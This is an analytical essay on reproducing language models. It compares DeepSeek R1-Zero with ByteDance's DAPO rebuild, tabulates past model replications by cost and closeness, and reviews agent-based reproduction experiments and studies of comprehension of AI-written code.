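ByteDance's team used the same batch structure as DeepSeek, so the batch structure can't explain why the team's first run fell short. The clipping limit is a more likely reason. For the first reinforcement-learning stage of R1, DeepSeek set ε to 10, which is 50 times the usual value. A token with a probability of 1% could then rise to 11% in one round, compared with 1.28% under ByteDance's revised limit. *DeepSeek-R1* says that this setting plays a crucial role because a low value cuts off learning from many tokens. It credits the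 researcher Zhibin Gou with proposing a large value.

Yu and colleagues had therefore identified the right problem but made a much smaller correction. But DeepSeek doesn't give the clipping value for R1-Zero or the Qwen run, so it is uncertain how much of the 17-point gap came from this setting.

They may have been too cautious about the lower limit on the probability ratio. They left it at 0.8 because they expected a looser limit to push the probabilities of rare tokens towards zero and reduce variety. DeepSeek set ε to 10, which puts the lower limit at −9. A ratio of two probabilities can't be negative, so DeepSeek effectively had no lower limit. Tang and colleagues also used only an upper limit.

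ByteDance removed the KL penalty, arguing that a model has to move far from its starting point to learn long reasoning. DeepSeek kept a weak penalty but replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, which let the model move just as far, but more gradually.

DeepSeek also allowed answers 60% longer than ByteDance did. Its Qwen model would have hit the limit less often, which may have avoided some of the problems with cut-off answers that ByteDance had to correct. R1-Zero started with the same limit as the Qwen model, but DeepSeek doubled it to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200 of 10,400, and R1-Zero's accuracy and answer length both jumped.

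The best-known observation about R1-Zero is what DeepSeek called an "aha moment", in which the model began to stop and reconsider, often with the word "wait". According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the word was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. The last increase came at about the same time as the increase in the length limit, so the extra room to reconsider may explain some of it, though it can't explain the earlier, smaller increase.

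DeepSeek's account also partly vindicates the teams that used PPO. PPO has a setting called λ, which determines how far it relies on its second network's predictions. In a test on a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO with λ at 0.95, the default in most public implementations, but came close to GRPO with λ at 1.0. An outsider who used the default could easily have blamed the algorithm for the poor result.

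Even the fuller account leaves a question about the training data. DeepSeek used 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps and says that this amounted to 1.6 passes through the data. That implies

32 × 10,400 / 1.6 = 208,000 questions

The preprint's table of reinforcement-learning data lists only about 80,000 reasoning questions, so R1-Zero's training would have made roughly four passes through them. R1-Zero may have been trained on a larger set, or one of the figures may be wrong.

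### What R1 cost

DeepSeek's disclosures include the cost of training, which CTV News notes was missing from the January version:

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Producing training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

R1-Zero belongs in the total because DeepSeek used its solutions to produce R1's first training examples. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that the company spent about $6 million on the base model, so the reasoning stages cost about 5% as much.

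The $294,000 in the table doesn't cover the experiments DeepSeek ran to find the method, the training of the Qwen model for more than 10,000 steps, or the people it paid to rewrite and check some of R1's first examples. DeepSeek first experimented on a model with about 30 billion parameters, using A100s, and also tried models with 7, 16 and 230 billion.

R1-Zero's training was also remarkably efficient. It took 198 hours on 512 GPUs and used 512 answers in each of its 10,400 steps, or 5.3 million answers. That gives

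101,000 × 3,600 / 5.3 million ≈ 69 GPU-seconds per answer

or about four cents. Hugging Face needed 144 to 240 GPU-seconds merely to generate each of R1's solutions for its February dataset, on similar chips. The comparison flatters DeepSeek, because R1-Zero wrote much shorter answers early in training. But DeepSeek's figure also includes the updates to the model.

Some of the difference probably comes from software. DeepSeek kept extra copies of the model's busiest parts so that no GPU held up the others. The model drafted several tokens at once and verified them, which shortened the wait for the longest answers. The programs that checked answers ran while the GPUs did other work. A team with the right formula but without this software could have paid several times as much for the same run.

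ByteDance's training compute can't be compared with DeepSeek's, because *DAPO* gives neither the number of GPUs nor the training time. ByteDance claims to have needed half as many steps as DeepSeek, but it counted only updates to the model, not the answers it generated and then discarded.

### How much 50% on AIME proves

A single attempt at AIME's 30 questions gives a very noisy score, so Yu and colleagues averaged 32 attempts at each question. With 960 answers in all, the standard error from sampling is at most

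√(0.5 × 0.5 / 960) ≈ 1.6 points

and about 2.3 points for a difference between two such scores. The steps of one, two and three points in ByteDance's table could therefore be chance, but those of six and eight probably are not. The 20-point improvement as a whole is far too large to be a sampling accident.

The three-point lead over DeepSeek is much less certain. Even if DeepSeek averaged 64 answers per question, the most it used for any test, the standard error of the difference would be about two points. The two runs also had different aims, since DeepSeek trained its Qwen model on three subjects and ByteDance trained only on mathematics. DeepSeek reports 55.0% on the science test GPQA and 40.2% on the programming test LiveCodeBench, while ByteDance reports only AIME. The fair conclusion is that ByteDance matched DeepSeek on one mathematics test.

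*DeepSeek-R1* calls AIME its primary validation set, the test a team uses to choose between versions, and ByteDance's team tracked AIME scores during training as it developed its method. Both companies' AIME scores may therefore be somewhat too high, as may OLMo's scores on the tests AI2 used while developing it.

Test contamination could also have raised the scores. AIME 2024 took place before Alibaba released Qwen 2.5, so the model's training text may have included the questions and answers. This would have affected both DeepSeek's and ByteDance's Qwen runs, so it casts more doubt on the scores themselves than on the comparison between them. For its own models, DeepSeek removed any training text that shared a sequence of ten words or symbols with a test question or solution. This removed about six million mathematics texts, but DeepSeek concedes that the method can't catch paraphrases.

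DeepSeek's best reply is an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model that Alibaba released in August 2024, before any company had launched a reasoning model. The AIME questions of 2025 did not exist yet. DeepSeek applied about 10,000 updates of reinforcement learning and compared the result with Alibaba's own instruction-trained version:

| Model | AIME 2024, % | AIME 2025, % |
|---|---|---|
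| Alibaba's instruction-trained version | 7.9 | 4.6 |
| After DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | 22.3 | 18.1 |

The advantage is 14.4 points on the older test and 13.5 on the newer one. If memorized answers had caused most of the advantage, it should have shrunk much more on the newer test. The result also makes it unlikely that reinforcement learning works only on models that have already seen the output of a reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1.

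### New ability or better use of an old one

A harder objection is that reinforcement learning, like LIMO's few hundred examples, may mostly have brought out what the base models already knew.

*DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that its base model had seen many worked solutions in pretraining, including answers on web pages written by OpenAI's models. The base model could therefore produce plausible attempts, and reinforcement learning selected the good ones. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately include the OpenAI text.

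The choice of base model matters. DeepSeek first tried a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one, but neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and both began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. DeepSeek concluded that the method needs a large model. But its own experiment with Qwen2-Math-7B, which is the same size as the smaller of those two models, succeeded. Apparently a small model can improve if it has already been trained on enough mathematics.

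Some groups have tried the method on even smaller models. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes a run of 1,500 steps on four H100s, with a 2-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. The model's answers could be at most 700 tokens long, about a ninetieth of R1-Zero's final limit. Such a run is cheap and can show that the algorithm works, but not whether a team could handle training with answers as long as R1-Zero's.

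One way to test how much a model has learned is to reward its answers at random. These rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so the updates should roughly cancel out. They may not cancel completely, because the clipping limit restrains increases in the probability of rare tokens but not of common ones. The model could drift towards its existing habits, which would raise its score if those habits suited mathematics. A gain from random rewards would suggest that the model already had much of the ability, but *DAPO* does not report this control.

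Another test is to give the base model many attempts at each question. If it eventually solves every question that the trained model can solve, training has only made success more reliable. If the trained model solves questions that the base model never does, it has learned something new. This test can also mislead, because a lucky guess at a whole-number answer counts as a solution.

Yu and colleagues' model raised its score from near 0% to 50% and checked its own steps more often, having hardly done so at the start. This supports the view that training adds new behaviour, but a score near zero doesn't prove that the base model lacked the mathematics. The model might instead have failed to finish its reasoning or state its answer properly. In R1-Zero, words such as "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as common, so the model must have used them from the start.

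*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) takes the more favourable side. Tang and colleagues think both sides are partly right. In their trillion-parameter run, the model first became able to solve new kinds of problems, then took much longer to become reliable at them.

### A repeat at full size

ByteDance's result matches DeepSeek's side experiment but is well below the full-sized R1-Zero, which scored 77.9% on AIME 2024. DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model, made by training the same Qwen 2.5 base model on R1's solutions, scored 72.6%. Reinforcement learning on that base model left it more than 20 points behind the distilled version.

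Tang's team came closest to repeating the work at R1's scale. Its model, Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, has a trillion parameters, compared with R1's 671 billion, and learned to reason without solutions written by people. The researchers describe its scores on seven mathematics tests as comparable to those of leading models. It needed fewer examples than a 104-billion-parameter version and reached a higher level of performance. These results are good evidence that another organisation can make R1-Zero's general approach work on a very large model.

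Tang and colleagues used a different base model from R1-Zero's and changed much of the recipe, so their work is not a strict replication. They ran three stages of reinforcement learning, with a round of self-distillation after the first. In that round, the model solved each problem several times. The team kept the shortest correct solution, had the model remove redundant passages, and trained the original base model on the edited solutions.

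They also had to deal with a fault that no description of GRPO would reveal. One program generated the answers and another updated the model, and because they rounded numbers differently, they assigned slightly different probabilities to the same token. The difference grew as answers became longer and could make training collapse. The team corrected for it by calculating ρ as the training program's probability divided by the generating program's. Starting again from the base model after the first stage also removed the error that had built up.

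Lack of money doesn't adequately explain why no one has repeated the work more closely. At DeepSeek's prices, the R1-Zero run would cost about $200,000, a tenth of the cost of repeating the main pretraining of Olmo 3 32B. It would need 512 GPUs for a little over eight days, and Hugging Face had used that many H100s to generate its first Open-R1 dataset. But a team would probably pay more than DeepSeek did, since it would have to write or adapt the software and allow for failed runs. It would also have less reason to try now that it can download R1 and newer reasoning models.

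## What the cases can show about rebuilding

The table below compares the main rebuilds on the five measures. It splits closeness to the original into recipe match and score match. "Unknown" marks values the teams did not publish. The compute column mixes units because the teams reported different ones.

| Rebuild | Calendar time | Staff | Compute | Undisclosed details the team had to settle | Recipe match | Score match |
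|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Leahy | unknown | 1 person, about 200 hours | 512 TPU v3 cores, about a week | dropout, learning-rate schedule, data | same size, own data | perplexity 2 to 13 times the original's |
| GPT-2, Brown students | at most 6 months | 2 students, hours unknown | about $50,000 per run | cleaning of web pages | close, own data | similar on most tests |
| GPT-J-6B | unknown | 1 main developer, hours unknown | 1.5 × 10²² operations | unknown | partial, own data | within 1.5 points on four tests |
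| GPT-NeoX-20B | 13 months | 5 core builders, hours unknown | 264,000 A100-hours with trials | training code, data, division among GPUs | partial, own data | about 1 point below an estimated GPT-3 of its size |
| OPT-175B | 3 months, without release | at most 25 person-months | 1.5 million A100-hours, about double in all | division among GPUs, rescue of diverging runs | close | about 2% below, disputed |
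| BLOOM | at least 14 months | about 8 person-years | 1.08 million A100-hours, about 2.7 times that in all | initialization, number format | partial by choice | no fair comparison |
| RedPajama-INCITE-7B | under 4 months | unknown | about 2.2 million V100-hours | at least 7, all about data | similar data, other design | 3.5 points below |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | under 4 months | 2 people, hours unknown | up to 126,000 TPU v4 chip-hours | spaces and line breaks | close | 2 points below |
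| OLMo 2 1.5B, partial rerun | unknown | 2 people, hours unknown | 1.9 × 10²¹ operations | none reported | almost exact | 0.4 points below |
| OpenR1-Distill-7B | 4 months | 44 contributors, hours unknown | unknown | data, learning rate, packing | close | 0.2 points below |
| DAPO, 32B | 8 weeks after R1 | 37 people, hours unknown | unknown | at least 4 changes to the algorithm | partial | level on one test |

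OPT is the only case with a usable figure for every measure, but its staff figure leaves out people who worked on data and evaluation. Working time is the worst-documented measure, although it matters a great deal to anyone planning a rebuild.

The eleven rows are also not fully independent observations. EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience all used Nvidia's Megatron code and took settings from the same OpenAI paper. The two LLaMA rebuilds used one dataset, and the two R1 projects started from Alibaba's Qwen models. If Megatron had been bad software, several of these projects might have failed together.

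These cases are imperfect evidence of how hard it would be to recreate a system whose code and weights are gone, or to replace one that still runs but that nobody fully understands. Several of their features make these tasks look easier than they would be, and others make them look harder.

### Knowing that the goal is reachable

Every team in the table knew that somebody had already built what it was trying to build. Black and colleagues considered the most important piece of knowledge behind progress in AI capabilities to be "the knowledge that scaling LLMs was possible in the first place." They thought the implementation mattered much less, and pointed to the many groups that had trained their own large models in the previous two years.

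That count includes only groups that succeeded. Black and colleagues were also defending their decision to release GPT-NeoX-20B, which would do little harm if, as they argued, implementation details are worth little. DeepMind's quick response to GPT-3 supports their argument, but DeepMind already had the staff and computers it needed.

A known result justifies spending money on an attempt. It also lets a team see when something is wrong. ByteDance's first reinforcement-learning run might have looked respectable if DeepSeek had not reported a much higher score from the same base model.

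People rebuilding a lost system would have most of this advantage too, because they would also know that it had worked. The bias is therefore small when we use the cases to estimate the cost of rebuilding a system, though it is large when we estimate the cost of inventing one. This assumes that somebody kept a record of how well the lost system performed.

The advantage is smaller for a system that nobody understands, because its engineers know that it works but not which parts it needs. For example, BLOOM had an extra normalization step that may have been unnecessary.

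### Borrowed code, newer chips and a living original

The replications relied on shared code and expert advice, so they make rebuilding look easier than it would be without that help. Cottier estimates that the lack of public training code caused only short delays, but EleutherAI and Meta already had Megatron, so his estimates cover only the code that was still missing. None of the large replications started without such libraries. A company that lost only its own training stack could still use the public libraries, so the cases would need little correction for their use of shared code. If the libraries were lost too, the cases would be a poor guide to rebuilding.

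Later hardware also makes rebuilding look easier than it would have been with the original equipment. OPT's 810,000 A100-hours of productive training would have taken about 2 million hours on the V100s that OpenAI used, assuming the same share of peak speed. Karpathy's nanochat showed that seven years of better chips and methods had lowered the cost of training GPT-2 about 590-fold. Such savings apply only to rebuilding old systems, so a team that has to replace a current system next month can't count on them.

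Access to the original matters most for the distilled models. Open-R1 trained its model on R1's own solutions, so it provides almost no evidence about rebuilding a system that no longer exists. Other teams used the original only for comparison, but a team rebuilding a lost model would have only its published scores. Different scoring rules can give identical models very different scores, as GPT-3's HellaSwag results suggest, so the team might finish a good rebuild and be unable to show that it was good. It could still succeed, though, since ByteDance's team had little more than a published score to aim at.

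### Failures that nobody published

Teams that give up rarely write a paper about it, so the published cases overstate how often rebuilding succeeds. A simple model gives an idea of the possible size of this bias. Let p be the true share of attempts that succeed, and let q be a failed team's chance of publishing relative to a successful team's. The share of successes among published attempts is then

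s = p / (p + q(1 − p))

Suppose that 90% of published attempts succeeded. If failed teams are a fifth as likely to publish as successful ones, the true success rate is 64%. If they are a tenth as likely, it is 47%. Nobody has measured this ratio for attempts to rebuild language models, so the published cases are compatible with anything from a high success rate to one below half.

A record of every attempt would give a better estimate. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 study in which Raff tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without using their authors' code. He succeeded with 162, or 64%, which matches the first figure above only by coincidence. His study predates GPT-3, so it can't have included the instabilities and cluster failures that Meta and BigScience faced.

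The visible record also includes unfinished projects. EleutherAI never trained its 175-billion-parameter model, and Open-R1 has announced only the first of its three steps. Both projects still count as successes in the table because each team completed something smaller.

Rebuilding also looks easier when a project has a smaller or different target from the original. GPT-NeoX-20B took less than a fifth as much computation as GPT-3. ByteDance matched only DeepSeek's side experiment, and BigScience did not have to match GPT-3 in English. The simplest correction is to treat each rebuild as evidence only about models up to its own size, because some of the worst problems with OPT did not appear in smaller models.

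These corrections overlap, so multiplying them all together would exaggerate the total. It makes more sense to rely on OPT, the case that needs the fewest. OPT was full-sized, and Meta did not train it on GPT-3's outputs, but Meta's engineers still had Megatron, newer chips and recent experience with large models. OPT therefore supports the claim that a well-funded, experienced team can come fairly close to a 2020 system in a few months. It provides little evidence about what an inexperienced team could do.

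### What an insider would have

Other features of the cases make rebuilding look harder than it would be for the original developer. EleutherAI's part-time volunteers, for example, waited months for GPUs. A company replacing its own system could assign full-time staff and use machines it already had. Meta and ByteDance also had these advantages, so this caveat applies mainly to the volunteer and academic projects.

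None of the teams that rebuilt a closed model had its makers' internal documents. Cottier thought that a full list of training settings would save a replication fairly little, but settings are only part of what papers leave out. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) examined 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing 23 machine-learning papers. The papers fully specified only 45.4% of these requirements, and 37.3% of those about writing the code. Missing settings accounted for about a quarter of the gaps.

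How much an insider gains depends on what kind of knowledge is missing. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (2026) separates the decisions a paper omits by how an outsider could recover them:

- Some can be found in the code of related papers. EleutherAI reused GPT-J's design in this way.
- Some follow from common practice in the field, such as standard ways of preparing data.
- The rest become clear only when somebody runs the program and watches what happens. BigScience learned that its starting weights were too large by watching a 104-billion-parameter model fail.

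Internal logs would help most with the last kind of decision, which is also the most expensive to recover at full scale. But even good logs may not show which changes were necessary, as Meta's OPT logbook illustrates. Engineers who remember the arguments for those changes may be more useful than the logs.

### Experiments that vary the documentation

A controlled trial of documentation would be too expensive with human teams and large models, but researchers have run such trials with AI agents and small models. The most relevant is *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, which covers 19 steps, each from one NanoGPT speedrun record to the next. The agents worked either with no hint or with pseudocode (an outline of the program), a prose description, a miniature paper, or a combination of these.

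The score is the fraction of the human speed-up that the agent recovered:

(old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

If the record fell from ten minutes to eight and the agent reached nine, it recovered half. The researchers tested four models with five ways of organizing the search for a solution, and repeated everything three times, for 6,840 runs in all. These are the average percentages recovered by two of the models, with the range across the five search methods:

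| Hints | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | under 20 | under 20 |
| Pseudocode | 40–43 | 7–20 |
| Prose description | 16–26 | 6–10 |
| Miniature paper | 12–25 | 9–20 |
| Pseudocode and prose | 27–38 | 20–28 |
| All three | 24–46 | 24–41 |

Pseudocode helped o3-mini, an OpenAI model, roughly twice as much as prose did. This is consistent with the earliest GPT-2 rebuilds, where working code was the most likely reason for the students' better result. But more documentation did not always help. Adding prose to the pseudocode lowered o3-mini's results with every search method. R1 usually did worse with a single hint than with none, apparently because it attempted complicated changes and wrote faulty code.

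One record depended on a software module that may have been too new to appear in the models' training data. When the researchers gave the models instructions for it, o3-mini's result fell from 10% to 6% and R1's from 9% to 7%.

The main tests always started from the correct code for the previous record, but somebody reconstructing a whole lost stack has to build on earlier reconstructions. The researchers therefore also had o3-mini continue from its own code, with all three hints. It recovered about 60% of the first speed-up, about 20% of the second and none of the third. When it started from the correct code, it recovered about 60% of the second. An imperfect copy of one layer can evidently make the next layer much harder to copy.

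Salunkhe and colleagues tested agents on a wider range of work. They chose 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference, and asked four agents to reproduce one main result from each. The best agent overall, which used DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had these results:

| What the paper's authors released | Reproduced |
|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | 14 of 34 |
| Code and data, no weights | 9 of 33 |
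| No code | 4 of 33 |

The gap between the first and last rows is 29 percentage points, with a standard error of about 10, so it is probably not due to chance. The middle row differs from each of the others by less than two standard errors. Salunkhe and colleagues did not assign papers to these groups at random, and authors who release everything may also write clearer papers or choose methods that are easier to repeat, so the gap may overstate the effect of the release. The agent failed on most of the papers in the first row even though it had everything, so documentation is not enough.

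Liu and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect. They converted papers and their code into a structured package that also records failed attempts and the reasons for each setting. With these packages, agents answered 93.7% of questions about the research correctly, up from 72.4%, but their success at reproducing it rose only from 57.4% to 64.4%. The packages evidently helped agents understand the research more than they helped them reproduce it. Liu and colleagues designed the format themselves, so someone else should repeat the comparison.

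Documentation also helps more with some methods than with others. In *ReproAgent* (2026), giving an agent a list of implementation requirements added 43.5 points to its score on one paper. Such a list made little difference on a paper about a type of physics model whose usual components are common in public code. The same is probably true of language models. By 2023 a team rebuilding LLaMA could find most of a standard training program in public, while a team trying to reproduce R1's reinforcement learning in early 2025 had much less to copy.

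### Agents as substitutes for engineers

Agents are useful in these experiments because researchers can run hundreds of identical copies, but they fail in ways that people might not. In Salunkhe and colleagues' tests, failed attempts used on average 29% of the available computing time. On the largest tasks, the agents used 6.2% of it and succeeded once in 48 attempts. Their most common mistake was implementing the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. Meta's engineers, by contrast, watched loss curves for two months and restarted the training run dozens of times.

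People can also ask for help. BigScience got answers from the developers of its software, and Geng and Liu got them from one of LLaMA's authors. The agents didn't have months to learn or colleagues to consult, so their success rates probably understate what a good team could do with the same documents. Raff's success rate without code was 64%, compared with 15% for the best agent on papers without code, which is consistent with this, though the papers and standards of success differed.

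There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because the speedrun's records were public and the models may have seen the solutions during training. The tasks are also small. Each speedrun program runs on one machine with eight GPUs, and Salunkhe and colleagues selected the cheapest experiment that supported each paper's main claim. Doing well on these tasks would not show that an agent could keep a thousand GPUs working.

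Passing a test doesn't prove that an agent has recovered the original method. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes agents that matched every result they were asked to match. They had to generate some of their own training samples because the papers they were replicating had not published the sampled points or random seeds. The study acknowledges that other programs might fit the same papers equally well. Human rebuilders can also match a score without matching the recipe.

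The agent experiments are therefore better evidence on the direction of an effect than on its size. They support the view that working code helps more than a description of it, and that errors accumulate when a team builds on its own reconstructions. They can't be used to estimate how many months a missing document would delay a group of engineers.

### When AI wrote the code

People wrote nearly all the code behind the early cases, and they could explain much of it. Newer systems may be different. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure is Anthropic's own and covers the whole company, so it doesn't show how much of the training stack Claude wrote or how well Anthropic's engineers know that stack.

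Experiments suggest that people understand code less well when an AI has written it for them. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer-science students built a small web game. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. The agent users finished faster and more accurately, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on questions about their own code. They were also not much better than the chatbot users at extending their code without AI help, and they were worse once the researchers adjusted for how well the first version worked.

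*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) reports a smaller effect among 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one short program alone and another with a chatbot, then searched both for errors the researchers had planted. On average, participants finished 20% faster and found 11% more errors when working with their own code. Those who relied heavily on the chatbot and engaged little with the task understood significantly less.

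Both experiments used small programs and tested people soon after they finished. Engineers rebuilding a lost system might have written it years earlier. They would have lost some of the advantage of having written the code, so the gap between human-written and AI-written code could be smaller than in these tests.

Whether AI helped write the code seems to matter less to a newcomer who still has it. In *Echoes of AI* (2025), researchers randomly assigned developers programs that other people had written with or without an AI assistant. The developers then extended these programs without using AI. The researchers found no clear evidence that the AI-assisted code was more efficient to extend, and any advantage in speed was small and unreliable. The study tested assistants rather than the agents that now write whole programs.

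People maintain code written by agents. Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?*, studied more than 1,000 files in 100 popular software projects and found that people made the large majority of changes to the AI-generated files. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) reports that people made 87.7% of such changes, or 83.7% if changes that name an agent as co-author are counted as the agent's. Some of those people may have used AI without recording it. Sawada and colleagues also found that developers changed AI-generated files less often than human-written ones, possibly because the files were sound or unimportant, or because people avoided touching them.

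Agents can also inherit problems from other agents' work. Pan and Wu (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, gave an agent the same task twice, once starting from human developers' earlier changes and once from its own. The agent did worse when starting from its own changes, mainly because the inherited code already failed earlier tests rather than because it was harder to work on. Those faults are easier to repair than a confusing design, if someone kept the tests.

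These studies concern the maintenance of existing code. None asked people to recreate an AI-written system after its code was gone, and none covered software for training large models. Without the code, engineers would depend on their memory and written records. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) warns that AI-assisted teams may lose both the shared understanding of how a system works and the recorded reasons for building it that way. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports that some teams accept working code before they understand it and later ask an AI to fix its bugs. Such a team might manage well until it also lost access to a capable AI.

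If such an AI were still available, the team might not need to understand the old code, because the AI could write new code to the same specification. Losing that understanding would then harm the team less than the human experiments suggest. But *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) points out that other people may be unable to maintain code even if it works and passes its tests. The team would also have to judge whether the new training code was right, and a fault like the one in Meta's early tensor-parallel code can give wrong results without causing a crash.

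AI-written systems could also leave better records than OPT or BLOOM did. Liu and colleagues note that when researchers work through an agent, their instructions, decisions and failed attempts already exist as text. A company that kept these conversations would have something like Meta's logbook for every project, without anyone having to write it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, records of earlier failures helped agents make faster progress on new work, but sometimes kept a capable agent from trying approaches that weren't in the records.
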